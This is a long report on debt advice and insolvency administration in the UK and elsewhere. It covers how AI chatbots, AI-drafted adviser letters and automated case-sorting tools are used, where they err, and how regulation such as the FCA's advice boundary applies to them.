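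A plan that takes every spare pound will fail at the first unexpected expense. Carol's £8.50 of savings is one way to leave a margin. For people with irregular earnings, the plan can set payments at what they can afford in a poor month and include optional extra payments in good months, as long as there is no penalty for missing the extra ones.

The agreement also needs a review date. For token payments, the Money and Pensions Service suggests three to six months, or a date tied to an expected change such as a benefit decision. Advisers who manage longer plans review them at least once a year. Software can detect signs of trouble before the review, such as a late payment, and offer a new assessment instead of sending a demand.

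A person shouldn't borrow to pay a debt. The FCA bans firms from pressing customers to borrow or sell their property, but this doesn't stop someone from taking out a payday loan unprompted. The system can ask where a large first payment will come from. If the answer is a loan or a relative's credit card, it should offer a smaller payment, even when the person is willing to go ahead.

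## Giving debt advice

Before Carol starts paying £85 a month, a debt adviser has to ask whether she should repay her £5,000 debt or apply for a debt relief order instead. This question is harder to automate than a budget, because a correct calculation can still lead to the wrong recommendation if one fact is missing.

Some people in debt now ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for help. Others speak to a human adviser who uses AI to write up the call, and others use an online tool from a charity or firm that the FCA has authorised to give debt advice. All three could use the same language model, but a charity or firm has to answer for its mistakes, while someone who relied on a general chatbot has nowhere obvious to complain.

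### Where information ends and advice begins

Impact on Urban Health's *Supporting households in energy debt* defines debt advice as two activities that need the FCA's permission. Debt counselling means advising a borrower how to clear a debt under a credit or hire agreement. Debt adjusting means negotiating with the lender on the borrower's behalf, or taking over the payments in return for money. Rent and council tax aren't owed under credit agreements, so advice about them alone falls outside the definition, although most people who need help have both kinds of debt.

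General information about debt needs no permission. It becomes advice when it steers a particular person towards a way of dealing with particular debts.

| What the person gets | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A web page listing the conditions for a debt relief order | Information |
| A calculator that subtracts spending from income | Information |
| "With your income and debts, apply for a debt relief order" | Advice |
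| A questionnaire that ends by recommending one option | Probably advice |
| Help with a council tax bill and nothing else | Outside debt counselling |

A label such as "for information only" doesn't settle the matter if the tool goes on to recommend something.

An authorised adviser must act in the client's best interests and look at their finances fully enough to give suitable advice. A client who gets bad advice can complain to the organisation and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. Someone who follows a general chatbot's advice can do neither. They could try suing the company that makes it, but few people in debt could afford to.

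The boundary can therefore lead a charity that wants to stay on the safe side to publish general pages, while a chatbot that no financial regulator oversees tells Carol exactly what to do. A critic quoted in mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools* complains that free AI tools offer "personalised-sounding answers at scale" while rules hold regulated firms back. She wants the FCA to enforce the boundary consistently, including for AI tools. She is talking about financial advice in general, but her point is stronger for debt, because people who ask about debt have less money to absorb a mistake.

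### Who asks a chatbot about debt

The best recent figures come from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 adults with bank accounts in April 2026. Few of them had looked for debt advice in the previous year. Nearly half of that group used AI to help, but the group is too small for the share to be precise. Overall, 16% of adults used AI for personal finance. Of these, 72% used it to summarise or explain information, 61% used it to suggest what they should do, and 24% gave it personal documents such as bank statements. People who ask AI what to do about their own card debt are asking for help that a firm would need authorisation to give.

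In the survey, 26% of adults considered AI tools a reliable source of financial information or advice, compared with 57% of those who used AI for their finances. When asked what someone could do if a general chatbot's investment advice went wrong, 40% of adults knew that no formal route exists. Among those who used AI for their finances, 41% chose at least one route that isn't available, such as the ombudsman, compared with 21% of all adults.

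Earlier research for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, found the same confusion. *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024) draws on interviews and discussions with 45 people. They assumed someone must be regulating AI tools that deal with money, and some expected the organisation offering the tool to refund their losses. They were open to using AI as a starting point on debt but thought a person in difficulty would need to talk to a human. When warned that they alone would bear the consequences, they wanted to check the answer with somebody else.

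DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 4,000 people. Its chapter on debt and financial advice tested only two uses, working out the tax on a pension withdrawal and researching investments, so it shows how people feel about using AI for money matters but not for debt. On the tax question, 32% were confident that AI would get the sum right and 34% were not, while 41% expected no compensation if it got the sum wrong.

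The same survey found that a third of AI users had noticed a problem with an answer, and that a tenth of those, or about three in every hundred users, had come to harm. That figure leaves out errors that people never discover. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a debt relief order, they may repay for five years and never learn that there was an alternative.

Younger adults are the most likely to ask AI for advice. In AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 35% of adults had asked an AI tool about a problem such as money, benefits, housing or the law. The share was 57% among people aged 25 to 34 and 11% among those aged 65 and over. However, McRae (2026), in *Gen Z still wants a human to help with debt advice*, reports that almost half of people aged 18 to 34 wouldn't use AI for any financial task. The two findings can both be true because AdviceUK's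 question also covered housing and legal problems, and young adults seem to be split between those who already use AI for advice and those who refuse to.

### What advisers see

Citizens Advice, a charity that gives regulated debt advice, meets people who have already asked a chatbot. Its response to an FCA consultation, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, reports chatbot answers that lack nuance and cite cases that don't exist. Some clients have acted on bad answers and ended up worse off. Others refuse to believe an adviser whose advice differs from the chatbot's answer.

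The charity doesn't count these cases, and advisers are more likely to meet people a chatbot let down than people it helped. Models have also improved quickly, and many now search the web before answering. But a better model would still have some of the reported problems. A chatbot that searches for the limits on debt relief orders will find pages from different years and different parts of the UK. The surplus limit in England and Wales, for instance, was £50 a month until 2021.

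When AdviceUK asked people to imagine an AI tool contradicting a free, independent advice service, 47% said they would follow the service and 12% the AI tool. AdviceUK represents such services, so it has an interest in the result. The remaining 41% gave neither answer, so an adviser can't assume they would follow the service. It probably helps to open the current official guidance with the client and find the condition that the chatbot got wrong, since a client who has just read one confident answer may not be persuaded by another.

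### How £10 changes the answer for Carol

Under the limits in place after June 2024, someone in England or Wales could apply for a debt relief order if they owed no more than £50,000 and had no more than £75 a month to spare. They could own a car worth less than £4,000 and up to £2,000 of other assets. The government changes these figures from time to time, so any tool has to look up the current ones.

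Suppose Carol has £5,000 of debt and £85 a month to spare, which is £10 too much to qualify for a debt relief order. If she gives a chatbot these figures and asks what to do, a good one will tell her that she doesn't qualify and suggest a repayment plan.

But Carol has left out her new glasses and dental charges, which come to about £120 a year, or £10 a month. Including them brings her surplus down to exactly £75.

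| | Surplus of £85 | Surplus of £75 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relief order | Not available | Available, if she meets the other conditions |
| Likely recommendation | Repayment plan | Debt relief order |
| Monthly payment | £85 | Nothing |
| Time until the debts are gone | 59 months, if creditors freeze interest | 12 months |
| Total she repays | £5,000 | Nothing |

Forgetting a £120 bill would cost her £5,000. The chatbot would have made no error of law or arithmetic, and its answer would count as correct on a benchmark that used the same facts. A human adviser might well have caught the problem by going through the year with her and asking about dentists, glasses, school uniforms and car repairs.

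Underestimating income also does damage. If the software missed £10 of Carol's income, she might apply for an order when she didn't qualify. The Official Receiver could refuse the order, or cancel it after discovering the extra income, and she would be back with her creditors months later. Even a successful order stays on a person's credit file for six years, so it isn't automatically the better choice for someone who could clear a small debt quickly.

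Counting her £300 refund as income would be worse, because the resulting £185 surplus would be so far over the limit that nothing would prompt a tool to mention debt relief orders.

Cases near a fixed limit need extra care. A self-service tool could refer everyone whose surplus is within £25 of the limit, above or below, to a human adviser who goes through the budget again. The adviser's job is to find real costs, and inventing a £10 expense to get Carol under the limit would expose her to prosecution.

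### Questions to ask before recommending anything

Citizens Advice's *Debt remedy tool*, a page that introduces StepChange's online questionnaire, explains that a person's options depend on their circumstances, how much they owe and what their creditors have already done. Citizens Advice publishes a separate version for each UK nation. An adviser, human or automated, needs answers to at least these questions before comparing solutions:

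- Where does the person live? Scotland has no debt relief orders. It has its own short form of bankruptcy for people with few assets, and a Debt Arrangement Scheme that freezes interest while someone repays in full. Northern Ireland sets its own limits.
- Has a creditor started court action? Someone in England or Wales who receives a county court claim usually has 14 days to reply, or 28 if they acknowledge it first. Missing the deadline can mean a default judgment, so the reply comes before any discussion of solutions.
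- Which debts are priorities? A person may be most worried about a card company that rings every day, while the unpaid council tax could bring bailiffs to the door.
- Are there rent arrears? A debt relief order can include them and stops the landlord chasing the money, but the landlord can still ask a court for possession of the home. The adviser may need to reach an agreement with the landlord first.
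- What does the person own, and what might they soon receive? Owning a home normally rules out a debt relief order. An inheritance during the year that the order lasts could lead the Official Receiver to cancel it.
- Is anyone else liable? An order that cancels Carol's share of a joint loan leaves the other borrower owing all of it.
- How old is each debt? In England and Wales a payment or a written admission can restart the six-year limit on suing for a card debt, if the limit hasn't already run out. A tool that suggests a goodwill payment of £5 could revive a claim that was about to expire.

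A fair way to test a chatbot on debt is to write cases whose right answer depends on one of these facts, leave that fact out, and count how often the chatbot asks for it. A test that supplies every fact measures how well the chatbot knows the rules, which is the easier part of the job.

### Letters written by AI and checked by advisers

After a call, National Debtline sends the client a letter confirming the advice. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) reports that software already produces these letters from templates, and that clients across the sector find such letters long, complicated and generic. Joseph is a director of the Money Advice Trust, which runs the helpline.

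Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) describes the trust's attempt to do better with a language model. The project gave the model the call transcript and the client's record, along with a sample letter, FCA guidelines and the quality standards of the Money and Pensions Service (MaPS), which paid for the work. Advisers typed a client's reference number into a web page and got back a draft in plain English with a list of next steps.

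The charity refined the drafts through several rounds of feedback, then ran two pilots with 20 advisers each. The advisers answered four questions about each letter.

| Advisers' verdict | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| The letter repeats the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Nothing expected is missing | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Nothing is there that shouldn't be | 60.2% | 74.6% |
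| The wording is accurate and clear | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| The letter passes on all four | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The advisers also rated each letter by colour. They rated 48.1% green (ready to send), 44.6% amber (fixable with two or three minutes of editing) and 7.3% red (not fixable with a quick edit).

These ratings overstate how accurate the letters were. In the second pilot, the advisers found that 18.9% of letters, about 70 of the 370, misstated the advice they had given. Since they rated only 7.3% of letters red, at least one letter in ten got the advice wrong and was still rated ready or quick to fix. Correcting such a letter may take only one changed sentence, but somebody has to notice the error. Otherwise Carol, for example, could be told by her adviser to apply for a debt relief order and then receive a letter that lists a payment of £85 a month as her next step.

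In the pilots, the advisers were the best people to check the letters because they had given the advice themselves. A colleague who hadn't taken the call would need the transcript to spot the same mistakes. Money Advice Trust has concluded that a working system will need some human oversight but hasn't decided how much. Joseph writes that people must always review the output.

The project probably won't save advisers time. The old letters took almost none, but someone must read every draft of the new ones, and editing the amber ones alone takes up to two and a quarter hours per 100 letters. The charity is spending this extra time to produce a better letter, but doesn't yet know whether it works. It plans to compare clients who get the two versions, which should show whether a clearer letter leads more people to take the next step.

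### Self-service tools from authorised bodies

StepChange already gives most of its advice online, largely through questionnaires that apply fixed rules. It also lists AI-enabled triage and support tools, meant to route people to the right help quickly, among the results of its partnerships in 2025. It gives no method or error rates, so it isn't clear how much the AI decides. If triage wrongly sends someone with a simple problem to wait for a phone adviser, they lose a little time, but if it sends someone with a court hearing that week to an online form, they may lose their home. A sensible design asks about court dates, bailiffs and eviction before anything else, and lets anyone switch to a person whatever the software has decided.

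The sector has begun to ask what a generative self-service tool would need to be safe. The Money Advice Liaison Group (MALG), which brings together advice bodies and creditors, ran a study with the AI company Wyser in early 2026. According to Credit Connect's *MALG secures funding for debt advice research* (2026), the researchers interviewed debt advice professionals one to one about the opportunities and risks of self-service tools, how clients behave when they use them, and how expectations of AI differ from the reality of advising people. They did not evaluate any product.

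The study produced a Safe-Use Framework with a three-level roadmap for AI in debt advice. According to Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026), the roadmap is meant to give advice bodies a shared vocabulary for current and later uses, and regulators a basis for guidance proportionate to the risk. The study found that complex cases, widespread vulnerability and a lack of public trust mean that nobody can simply switch on self-service AI. Wyser's founder, Mark Pearce, sees value in cutting paperwork and in self-service tools "for the right clients at the right moments". MALG's chief executive, Peg Alexander, says technology can't fix falling funding, the loss of experienced advisers, or budgets in which clients spend more than they earn.

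Interviews can show what worries advisers, but not whether a tool gives good advice. Wyser also has a commercial interest in the sector adopting AI, though its conclusions here are cautious. In November 2026 MALG announced a second project with Wyser, to help advisers and clients use AI safely. One reason was the study's finding that advisers need the confidence to judge AI as well as use it.

Public funding may encourage debt advice providers to use more automation. In a June paper on the future of national debt advice in England, MaPS (2026) asked providers how they would use technology for triage, adviser support and case records. It also asked about "agentic AI", meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions, with human oversight and a way to pass cases to a person. The paper is exploratory and commits no money. MaPS also asked how to stop funding from rewarding volume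 or low unit cost too heavily, since a provider paid per client would gain from a tool that finishes quickly but skips questions about a client's particular circumstances.

### Solutions that pay the seller

Free advice competes with companies that earn fees from individual voluntary arrangements (IVAs). Nobody earns a comparable fee from a debt relief order.

Many people reach an IVA through a lead generator, a business that advertises on search engines and social media, collects details through an online form and sells them on. Some adverts look like those of a charity or a government scheme. A site that only collects details may not count as giving debt advice, in which case the FCA's rules on advice don't apply to it. Some firms, known as debt packagers, gave advice and then took a fee for referring the client to an IVA provider. The FCA found that some of them appeared to have altered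 the figures for clients' income and spending so that the clients would qualify for an IVA. It banned the referral fees from October 2023.

An invented version of Carol's case shows what such an alteration is worth. Suppose she owes £12,000 and an IVA provider charges £3,500 in total. She would pay £85 a month for five years, or £5,100 in all. The provider would keep £3,500 and the creditors would share £1,600, about 13p for each pound owed.

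If her surplus is £85, the IVA might still be a reasonable deal for her, provided the creditors accept it. An ordinary repayment plan would take almost 12 years. If her surplus is £75, she could have a debt relief order and pay nothing. A seller who earns £3,500 from an IVA and nothing from a debt relief order has no financial incentive to check for missing expenses, such as dental costs, that would lower her surplus. If she later misses payments and the IVA fails, the creditors can pursue her again for what is left, and much of what she has paid will have gone on fees.

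A conversational agent could make this kind of selling cheaper and more persuasive, and a lead generator that judged the agent by sign-ups could end up with one that skipped awkward questions. A regulator could test for this by giving the agent the same case with and without the £120 bill and checking whether the recommendation changes as it should.

In its consumer research, the FCA described a hypothetical AI that reviews what someone owes and, with permission, applies for a consolidation loan if the loan would lower their repayments. Of the people shown this idea, 35% said they would use a version that only made suggestions, 31% one that acted with permission each time, and 21% one that acted alone.

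Lower monthly repayments are a poor goal for such a system. A £5,000 loan at 15% a year costs about £173 a month over three years and £96 a month over seven. The longer loan meets that goal, but it raises the total interest from about £1,240 to £3,100, and Carol still couldn't afford it. An AI that earned commission on the loan would have even less incentive to mention that she might not need to repay at all.

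### Automated bankruptcy help in the United States

In the United States, normally only lawyers may advise debtors on which chapter of the Bankruptcy Code to use or which possessions they can protect. Other people may fill in the forms for a fee, but they may not give legal advice.

A federal appeals court applied that line to software in 2007, in *In re Reynoso*. The debtor had paid for access to a website that advertised an "expert system" with knowledge of bankruptcy law. From his answers to its questions, the program chose which legal protections to claim for his property and produced the forms, in which the trustee noticed errors. The court ruled that the software's owners had practised law without a licence, because their program did more than copy a client's words into forms. By the same reasoning, the owners of a paid chatbot that chose someone's bankruptcy chapter and exemptions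 today would also be practising law without a licence.

Upsolve, an American nonprofit, provides most of the benefit of automation within the rules. Its free software turns people's answers into the court forms for simple Chapter 7 cases, and a lawyer checks the forms for mistakes before filing. Upsolve leaves complicated cases to private lawyers, so the software handles only cases where there is little to decide.

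Exaggerated claims are a separate problem. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had marketed its service as a "robot lawyer". The regulator alleged the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A firm selling automated debt advice in the United States would need test results before claiming that its product is as good as a human adviser.

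### Imperfect advice now or good advice later

The case for letting people use these tools anyway is that many can't get anything better. AdviceUK found that 31% of people who had sought free, independent advice on any kind of problem had at least one issue on which they got no help, waited over a month or were still waiting. For council tax the figure was 26%. Official estimates may also understate the need. Centre for Responsible Credit's *The need for debt advice and the challenges ahead* argues that the MaPS definition leaves out 5 million people who clearly need debt advice, and a third of those already receiving it.

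People can also use a chatbot at any hour and without embarrassment. In AdviceUK's poll, 21% of those who hadn't sought advice about a problem were too embarrassed to, and 25% didn't know where to go. In the FCA's survey, 31% of AI users saw a benefit in not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person.

Whether imperfect advice is better than waiting depends on what a mistake costs and whether anyone will correct it. If Carol's creditors keep charging 24% a year, waiting a month for an adviser costs her about £100 in interest. If she acts on a wrong answer and spends five years on a repayment plan she didn't need, she loses £5,000. On these rough figures, instant advice is better than waiting for an adviser who gets it right only if it is wrong less than once in 50 times.

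If an adviser reviewed the plan after a year, Carol would have lost £1,020 and could still apply for the order. Instant advice could then be wrong almost one time in ten and still be better on balance. A later review by a person is therefore very valuable, and it's much easier to arrange when a charity runs the tool than when Carol asks a chatbot on her own.

The risks and benefits of using a chatbot for debt advice depend on the person's situation. Someone with a county court claim can't safely wait a month for an adviser, and a chatbot that only gets them to reply in time has dealt with most of what is urgent. Someone who would never have contacted an adviser benefits if the chatbot's answers are right more often than their own guesses. But an IVA, a consolidation loan or the sale of a car is hard to reverse, so nobody should take those steps on a chatbot's advice alone. Using a chatbot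 to list debts, draft a budget, explain a letter or find a free adviser's number carries far less risk, and people could do all of these while they wait for an adviser.

There is little evidence on whether people do better with a human adviser than with an online tool. In AdviceUK's poll, 74% of those who got free advice said it had solved the problem, improved things or stopped them getting worse, but the poll had no comparison group. A review for Christians Against Poverty, a debt charity, found that researchers had rarely examined how the way people get debt advice affects the outcome. To settle the question, trials would have to follow similar people using online tools or human advice for a year or more and measure how much they still owed.

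Online tools also can't help everyone. Citizens Advice estimates that 1.6 million UK adults have no phone, tablet or laptop, and in AdviceUK's poll 20% of people who had sought advice had encountered services available only online. If a charity paid for its chatbot by employing fewer people to answer the phone, people who can't use online tools would wait longer than they do now.

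## Sorting and processing insolvency cases

Suppose Carol's adviser finds the missing £10 and applies for a debt relief order. The application goes to the Insolvency Service, the government agency that employs the Official Receivers. Officials have to decide whether she is in the right procedure, whether they can approve the application without a closer look, whether anything in it suggests misconduct, and whether she needs extra support to deal with the agency. Software can help with each of these decisions, but some mistakes do far more damage than others.

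In the year to March 2026, the Insolvency Service made 48,850 debt relief orders, took on about 8,000 new bankruptcies and granted 80,542 Breathing Space pauses, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). But officials don't choose the route for most people, because private firms arrange IVAs. Of the 11,223 people who entered insolvency in England and Wales in May 2026, 57% did so through an IVA, according to The Gazette's *Individual insolvency statistics* (2026).

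### What the UK Insolvency Service runs

The Insolvency Service's public webchat uses generative AI to answer questions about insolvency. Before people start, the agency warns them that the chatbot's answers may be wrong or incomplete and aren't official advice, and tells them not to enter personal, confidential or sensitive information.

These warnings are honest, but they rule out the question many people most want to ask. Carol could use the webchat to find out how long a debt relief order lasts, but she couldn't find out whether she qualifies without typing in her income, debts and dental costs. Some people will type these in anyway, so a carefully designed webchat would detect personal details, stop, and give the number of a free debt adviser.

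The agency has also built chatbots for its own staff. In February 2025 a minister told Parliament that it had tried three, all based on a large language model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Insolvency Service* (2025). By March 2026 it had put two into everyday use and was still testing one that answers customers' common questions. Its annual report gives no error rates for them. In a separate exercise begun in late 2024, consultants narrowed 80 possible uses of AI at the agency to 29 and then to five priorities, according to TechInformed. The five include a chatbot for the public, a tool to look for fraud in financial data, and a tool to help staff decide which cases to take first.

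The change most likely to help people in debt is a new link that sends applications straight from debt advisers' systems to the agency's, and it doesn't use AI. Advisers used to enter each client's details twice, once in their own system and again on the agency's forms. Government Technology's *New tech to improve access to debt relief* reports that the link is live and that the Money and Pensions Service paid the £900,000 it cost.

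The agency estimates that the link would save 45 minutes on each of about 42,000 applications a year. If every advice organisation connects, that comes to 31,500 hours, or the work of roughly 20 full-time advisers. At £20 an hour, the link would pay for itself in about 17 months. But retyping the figures gave advisers a chance to notice mistakes. A summary screen that the adviser has to confirm would restore that chance and take a minute or two.

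A new case management system for bankruptcies, INSSight, has caused more trouble. The agency moved about 500 million records into it and launched it late, in November 2025. The share of reports that reached creditors within 15 days of the interview with the bankrupt person or company director fell from 93% to 81% over the year. The number of bankruptcy restrictions, which limit what a person guilty of misconduct may do after bankruptcy, fell from 131 to 93. The agency blamed the changeover and expected normal service from June 2026.

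The Insolvency Service's most developed plans for using AI in investigations concern company directors. *Insolvency Service turns to AI in crackdown on rogue directors* (Ingham, 2026) reports that a 50-strong taskforce will use AI analytics to find directors who liquidate companies to avoid tax. The Insolvency Service (2026) also plans to design a trial of data analysis to identify the cases causing the most harm.

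### How a report on a director reaches an investigator

The best-documented sorting system also deals with company directors and doesn't score consumer debtors. When a company becomes insolvent, the person handling the insolvency must report on how its directors behaved. About 25,000 of these reports arrive each year, and a rules engine reads every one. The Insolvency Service's *Director Conduct Reporting Service*, a public transparency record, describes the process:

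1. The insolvency practitioner or Official Receiver fills in an online form. The early sections cover the company, its directors and the insolvency.
2. Ten further sections cover possible misconduct. Each opens with a main question, and a "yes" brings up more detailed ones. A "no" moves the form on to the next section.
3. After submission, the rules engine compares the answers with fixed conditions written in advance.
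4. Each matter of concern scores 10 points, up to a maximum of 130.
5. If the answers meet the conditions, the engine marks the report "sift in" and emails the agency the score, the reasons and all the answers. Otherwise it marks the report "sift out".
6. The person who wrote the report learns the outcome but not the score.
7. A member of staff reads every report that the engine has sifted in, makes further enquiries and decides whether to open a full investigation.

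The engine selects 8,500 to 9,000 reports a year for human review, or about 35% of the total. It can't disqualify anyone, and a person reads each selected report before any investigation starts. The score reflects how many concerns a report raises, not how serious they are, so a director with one grave allegation gets 10 points and a director with three minor ones gets 30. Staff who worked through the reports in order of score would reach the director with the minor allegations first.

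The other 16,000 or so reports go unread unless new information arrives or the report's author asks for a review. The agency runs automated tests on every combination of answers, which show that the engine follows its rules but not whether those rules identify serious misconduct. If one in 100 of the unread reports involved serious misconduct, the agency would miss 160 cases a year. Staff could check for missed cases by reading a random 300 of these reports each year, about 2%.

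### How other countries divide the work

American bankruptcy law uses a formula to decide who qualifies for the quick Chapter 7 procedure. This formula, called the means test, averages a person's income over the six months before filing and compares it with the median for their state. People below the median pass. For those above it, a further calculation may raise a "presumption of abuse", which they can rebut by showing special circumstances. An official called the US Trustee reviews the case, and only a judge can dismiss it.

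Like Robodebt, the test relies on an average. Someone who earned $7,000 a month for five months and then lost their job has a six-month average of $5,833 a month, or $70,000 a year, although they now earn nothing. In some states, that is above the median income for a single person. The formula does much less harm than Robodebt because its result is only a presumption, which the person can challenge in court.

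American law also requires officials to audit at least one in every 250 individual cases, chosen at random, and cases with income or spending that is unusual for the district. The random audits show how much misreporting the targeted ones miss. The government has at times suspended the audits to save money.

Canadian law normally discharges a first-time bankrupt automatically after nine months, or after 21 months if they have surplus income. A creditor, the trustee or the federal Superintendent of Bankruptcy can object, but they have to give reasons, and a court can then decide.

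Australia has a repayment procedure similar to the IVA, called a debt agreement. *Routes into Insolvency and a Single Portal* (Spooner, 2024), a report for the Insolvency Service's review of personal insolvency, describes recent Australian reforms that cap total payments as a percentage of after-tax income. Software can check whether an agreement meets this cap. Officials can also protect debtors by refusing agreements that would cause undue hardship, but that decision takes judgement.

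The law in these countries is easy to find, but it is hard to find out how each office's software applies it. Scotland's insolvency office, the Accountant in Bankruptcy (AiB), has published mostly plans. In its *AiB Digital Strategy 2026-2030*, the office promises to explore AI and predictive analytics, and to test them in a separate environment before using them on real cases.

### What each kind of mistake costs

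#### The wrong procedure

Someone who owes £30,000 and is £5 a month over the limit for a debt relief order may pay about £4,800 into an IVA over five years. On Spooner's figures, £3,650 of that goes on fees and £1,150 goes to creditors, which is close to the amounts in the invented example of Carol's IVA. Over the past ten years, between 25% and 40% of IVAs have ended early. Some people can't use any of these options because they are over the limits for a debt relief order, can't afford the £680 bankruptcy fee and have too little income for an IVA.

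Spooner chaired workshops where advisers, creditors and insolvency professionals discussed a single online portal that would take someone's details and direct them to a procedure. Some liked the idea, but participants broadly agreed that a portal wouldn't solve the problem alone. It would have to compete with adverts from lead generators, whose websites work in much the same way, and it wouldn't reach people who come to insolvency through a creditor's collection process. The strongest support was for independent advice before any procedure, under one set of rules, with compensation for people who get bad advice.

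Participants also suggested barring anyone who qualifies for a debt relief order from entering an IVA. Software could check the eligibility limits in seconds, but an absolute bar would be too crude, because someone expecting an inheritance might sensibly avoid an order that the inheritance would end. It would be better for the check to pause the IVA until an independent adviser had spoken to the person. According to ICAS's *Personal Insolvency Review*, the Insolvency Service is considering the more radical option of a single procedure for most consumers, possibly based on the debt relief order.

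#### False suspicion and missed abuse

Bankruptcy restrictions can last two to 15 years. During that time the person can't act as a company director without a court's permission, and must disclose the restrictions when borrowing £500 or more. An unfounded accusation is also frightening for someone who has just lost their home or business.

In 2025–26 there was about one set of restrictions for every 86 new bankruptcies. When misconduct is this rare, most of the people a predictive model flags will be innocent, as with the crisis detector in the earlier example. A flag should therefore lead to an ordinary question, such as "What was this payment for?", and never to a letter that alleges fraud.

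Failing to detect real abuse also harms people. In one case from the annual report, a bankrupt person kept taking money from the public while hiding the bankruptcy and several bank accounts. The Official Receiver found the false statements, and the person went to prison. Nobody could have detected this from the application alone, because it depended on accounts the person had left out. According to ICAS, the Insolvency Service wants to use data to identify cases of concern instead of investigating everyone intrusively. That would spare many honest people, provided the agency also checks some cases at random.

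#### Illness mistaken for a refusal to cooperate

People in insolvency must by law answer questions and report changes. If they don't, an Official Receiver can revoke a debt relief order or ask a court to suspend a bankrupt's discharge. Software records only that a deadline was missed, not whether the person was hiding money or in hospital.

The Insolvency Service's internal guidance, *I need urgent help with a distressed customer*, tells staff to invite every customer to disclose difficulties and to listen for clues such as a mention of a carer or a hospital stay. Staff can use a checklist called BRUCE (behaviour and talk, remembering, understanding, communicating and evaluating) to spot problems with mental capacity. They should agree to low-risk changes, such as writing by email or dealing with a relative, without asking for medical evidence.

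The guidance is humane, though it warns that disclosing a vulnerability doesn't completely excuse anyone from engaging. Its weakness is in record-keeping. Staff couldn't delete notes from the old case system, so the agency told them to keep details of vulnerability in a separate file and refer to it in the case notes. An automatic reminder that checked only the deadline would go out whatever that file contained. The agency planned to revise this advice once INSSight was running. In March 2026, when asked which fields its case system required staff to complete, including any flags for vulnerability, the Insolvency Service (2026) replied that it held no such information.

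A rule can also penalise someone who has done nothing wrong. Spooner cites a High Court case about a disabled person named Howard, who lost a debt relief order when a late payment of tax credits took them over the limit. The law allowed the Official Receiver to end the order but not to adjust it. Software that detected such payments automatically would produce more cases like Howard's. To prevent this, Parliament would have to change the rule, for example by letting people keep the order and pay something towards their debts.

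### Invented cases in bankruptcy filings

AI also causes errors in court filings. In *In re Martin*, a Chapter 13 case before a Chicago bankruptcy judge, a creditor objected to the debtor's repayment plan, and the debtor's lawyer replied with a brief that relied on four earlier decisions. None of them existed as the brief described them, and the quotations were false. The lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research and hadn't checked its answers. In 2025 the judge ordered the lawyer and the firm to pay $5,500, and sent the lawyer and a senior colleague to a training session on AI.

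Consumer bankruptcy is especially exposed to the problem of language models inventing court cases. Law firms handle many bankruptcies for modest fees, and some people file without a lawyer and can't easily search a legal database. Newer models that look up sources invent fewer cases, but they can still misdescribe a real one, which is harder to spot.

Courts could check automatically whether each cited case exists and contains the quoted words, much as the Los Angeles tool checked quotations against the case file. But they shouldn't automatically reject a filing that fails the check. A person without a lawyer may be right that a debt is too old to enforce, yet support the argument with a case that a chatbot made up. The court should ignore the made-up citation and consider the argument. Lawyers deserve less leeway because clients pay them to check their citations.

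### Records that outlast the debt

Lenders' scoring software can count an insolvency against a person for years after the law cancels the debt. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. Two people had completed insolvency, and a court had released them from their remaining debts. The official German register shows such a release for six months, but SCHUFA copied the entry and kept it for three years.

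The court ruled that a private credit bureau may not keep information about a person's release from debt for longer than the public register does, which is six months. If a bureau keeps it longer, the person can demand that the bureau delete it. The release is meant to let people take part in economic life again, and lenders always treat a record of it as a bad sign. The court left German judges to decide whether a bureau may hold its own copy during the six months. Earlier that year, SCHUFA had already shortened its retention period to six months.

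British credit files show a debt relief order for six years, while the official register removes it about 15 months after it starts. If credit files had to remove it when the register does, as an EU ruling requires, it would disappear almost five years sooner, but that ruling doesn't bind British courts. American law lets credit bureaus report a bankruptcy for up to ten years.

Lenders can reply that a past insolvency helps them predict who will repay. The economist David Musto found in 2004 that when bankruptcies were removed from American credit files, people's scores rose and they borrowed more, but they later defaulted more often. Deleting the record sooner may therefore cost lenders money, and other borrowers may pay part of it. But that argument would justify keeping the record for as long as it predicts anything, which could be for life. Lawmakers should decide how long a cancelled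 debt counts against someone, and credit bureaus are not neutral on the question.

### What software can decide alone

Software can safely grant people what they are clearly entitled to. If an approved adviser submits a complete application that passes every check, the office loses little by approving it at once. The same goes for starting a Breathing Space, ending a bankruptcy on its due date or deleting an expired record. Software shouldn't refuse an application, revoke an order or accuse anyone of misconduct, because these decisions take something away from a person who may not be well enough to object.

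Easy approval risks inviting abuse. In the year to April 2026, the Insolvency Service refused 375 applications for debt relief orders and revoked 315 orders (Insolvency Service, 2026), which gives some idea of the scale. The table groups the reasons for these decisions.

| Reason | Applications refused | Orders revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Another insolvency procedure, current or past | 207 | 10 |
| Over a limit on debts, assets or income, or owned a home | 52 | 235 |
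| Paid one creditor ahead of others, or sold property too cheaply | 87 | 0 |
| Other reasons | 29 | 70 |
| Total | 375 | 315 |

The agency revoked about one order for every 155 it made. Many of the people whose orders it revoked were probably not dishonest, since some will have had a windfall like Howard's, and 24 had died. The agency cited incomplete, incorrect or misleading information as its reason in only 14 cases.

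These are only the cases that came to light, so the true level of abuse could be higher. On Spooner's figures, creditors gain about £1,150 if someone enters an IVA instead of getting a debt relief order. If an official spent an hour checking every application, at £20 an hour, more than one in 58 would have to be wrong for the checks to pay for themselves. Checking 1,000 random applications this way would cost £20,000 and show whether the error rate is near that level.

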